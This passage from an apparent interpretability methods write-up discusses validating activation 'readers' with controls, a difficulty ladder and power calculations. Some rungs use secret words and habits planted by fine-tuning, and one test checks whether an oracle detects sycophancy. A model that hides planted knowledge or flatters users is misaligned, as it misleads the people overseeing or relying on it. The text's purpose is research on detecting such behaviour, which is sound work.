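The researchers demonstrated the difference on features from sparse autoencoders. They accepted a feature as representing a next word if that word was more than four times as common where the feature was active as overall. They also tested 16 empty features, including random directions and noisy copies of real features. The test rejected all 16, for a null acceptance rate of zero.

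They then removed accepted features from the model one at a time and checked whether this worsened its predictions of the associated word more than its other predictions. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of matched controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with other words. Acceptance was therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted features lacked support from this test.

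A perfect score on the 16 empty features was also easy to achieve, because none of those features scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4, while the real features behind the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. The researchers write that this set "tests little". Rejecting random vectors is a similarly easy test for a reader, and activations from closely matched prompts would be a harder one.

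The removal test might have missed real effects, so the researchers ran a positive control in which they removed directions calculated to influence the word in question. In two of the four setups, this often hurt other predictions more than the intended ones, which made the control invalid. In the other two, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the accepted features. Low sensitivity therefore explains little of the shortfall in those two setups, although the researchers had used the same measure to decide which setups were valid.

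The consequence agreement rate also depends on which consequence a researcher picks. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A failed intervention may likewise mean that the reader's report was wrong or that the experimenter tested the wrong consequence.

### A ladder of positive controls

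One positive control shows that a reader can do something, but the real question may be much harder. A series of controls of rising difficulty shows roughly where the reader stops working. Existing experiments supply the rungs for such a ladder:

| Positive control | What the reader has to do | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The text being read states the answer | Recover a few words | 2 to 11 of 16, depending on wording (*Committed Before Reasoning*) |
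| New classification tasks about a text | Recover a property of the text | 84% to 93%, with chance at 50% (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*) |
| A steering vector too weak to change the reply | Detect something that the text doesn't show | Succeeded for one concept (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*) |
| A secret word planted by fine-tuning | Name a fact missing from the text | 21% of words, for the original activation oracles |
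| A habit planted by fine-tuning | Describe a general tendency, not a single word | Depends strongly on how the model was trained (Szablewski and colleagues) |

The results come from different readers and scoring methods, so the percentages don't show how quickly the difficulty rises. An experimenter would run every rung with the same reader and layer, and with wording as close as possible to the real question. The steering rung can be repeated with progressively weaker vectors. The lowest strength at which the reader still does better than with no vector is the weakest signal it can detect.

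The first two rungs test only whether the reader can recover text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* took its oracle's scores of 84% to 93% as a sign that the oracle had learned to read activations in general. Tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic can't establish that, but they do show that the training worked, which helps in interpreting a later failure on a harder test.

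Reblitz-Richardson uses the word "ladder" slightly differently, for a scale on which to place a single measurement. The floor is at the bottom, the results for matched random vectors come next, and the results for cases known to be genuine should be near the top. In one test of whether directions in a model were related to morality, the positive control, a set of directions known to be moral, scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the cut-off of 0.557 set by the random vectors. Because the test couldn't recognise known moral directions, a low score for any other direction wouldn't have shown that it was unrelated to morality.

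He also recommends measuring a second outcome that the same intervention should affect. Copying activations between two runs of Llama had erratic effects on whether the model refused requests, which made the procedure look broken. But the same copying consistently shifted the model's moral judgments, so the procedure worked and the problem was the refusal measure. A similar test for a reader is to use the same activation to ask it about both the topic of the text and the model's uncertainty. If the reader gets the topic right, the injection is working.

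### Calculating power in advance

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that the test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. Reblitz-Richardson advises calculating the minimum detectable effect before an experiment and reporting it with any null result.

The sycophancy test of Jakkli and colleagues shows why. If a reader is only guessing, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

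√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. With ten in each, this is 0.13, so an AUC has to exceed about 0.76 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The minimum detectable effect is a true AUC of about 0.83, which happens to be the value that Bauer and colleagues found on their task. An oracle that good would still have failed the test one time in five. With 100 cases in each group, the minimum falls to about 0.61. Jakkli and colleagues had found about 200 suitable prompts, so a larger test was within reach.

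Collecting more data doesn't always make an experiment conclusive. In the Llama case, the model already refused the requests between 83% and 100% of the time, so its refusal score could hardly rise. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved results that no feasible number of extra examples would settle the question, and so avoided running them. Measuring accuracy has the same problem when an oracle always answers "No". On a balanced test, a thousand more items would only confirm that it scores 50%, while the probabilities it assigns to its answers might show a clear difference after a few dozen.
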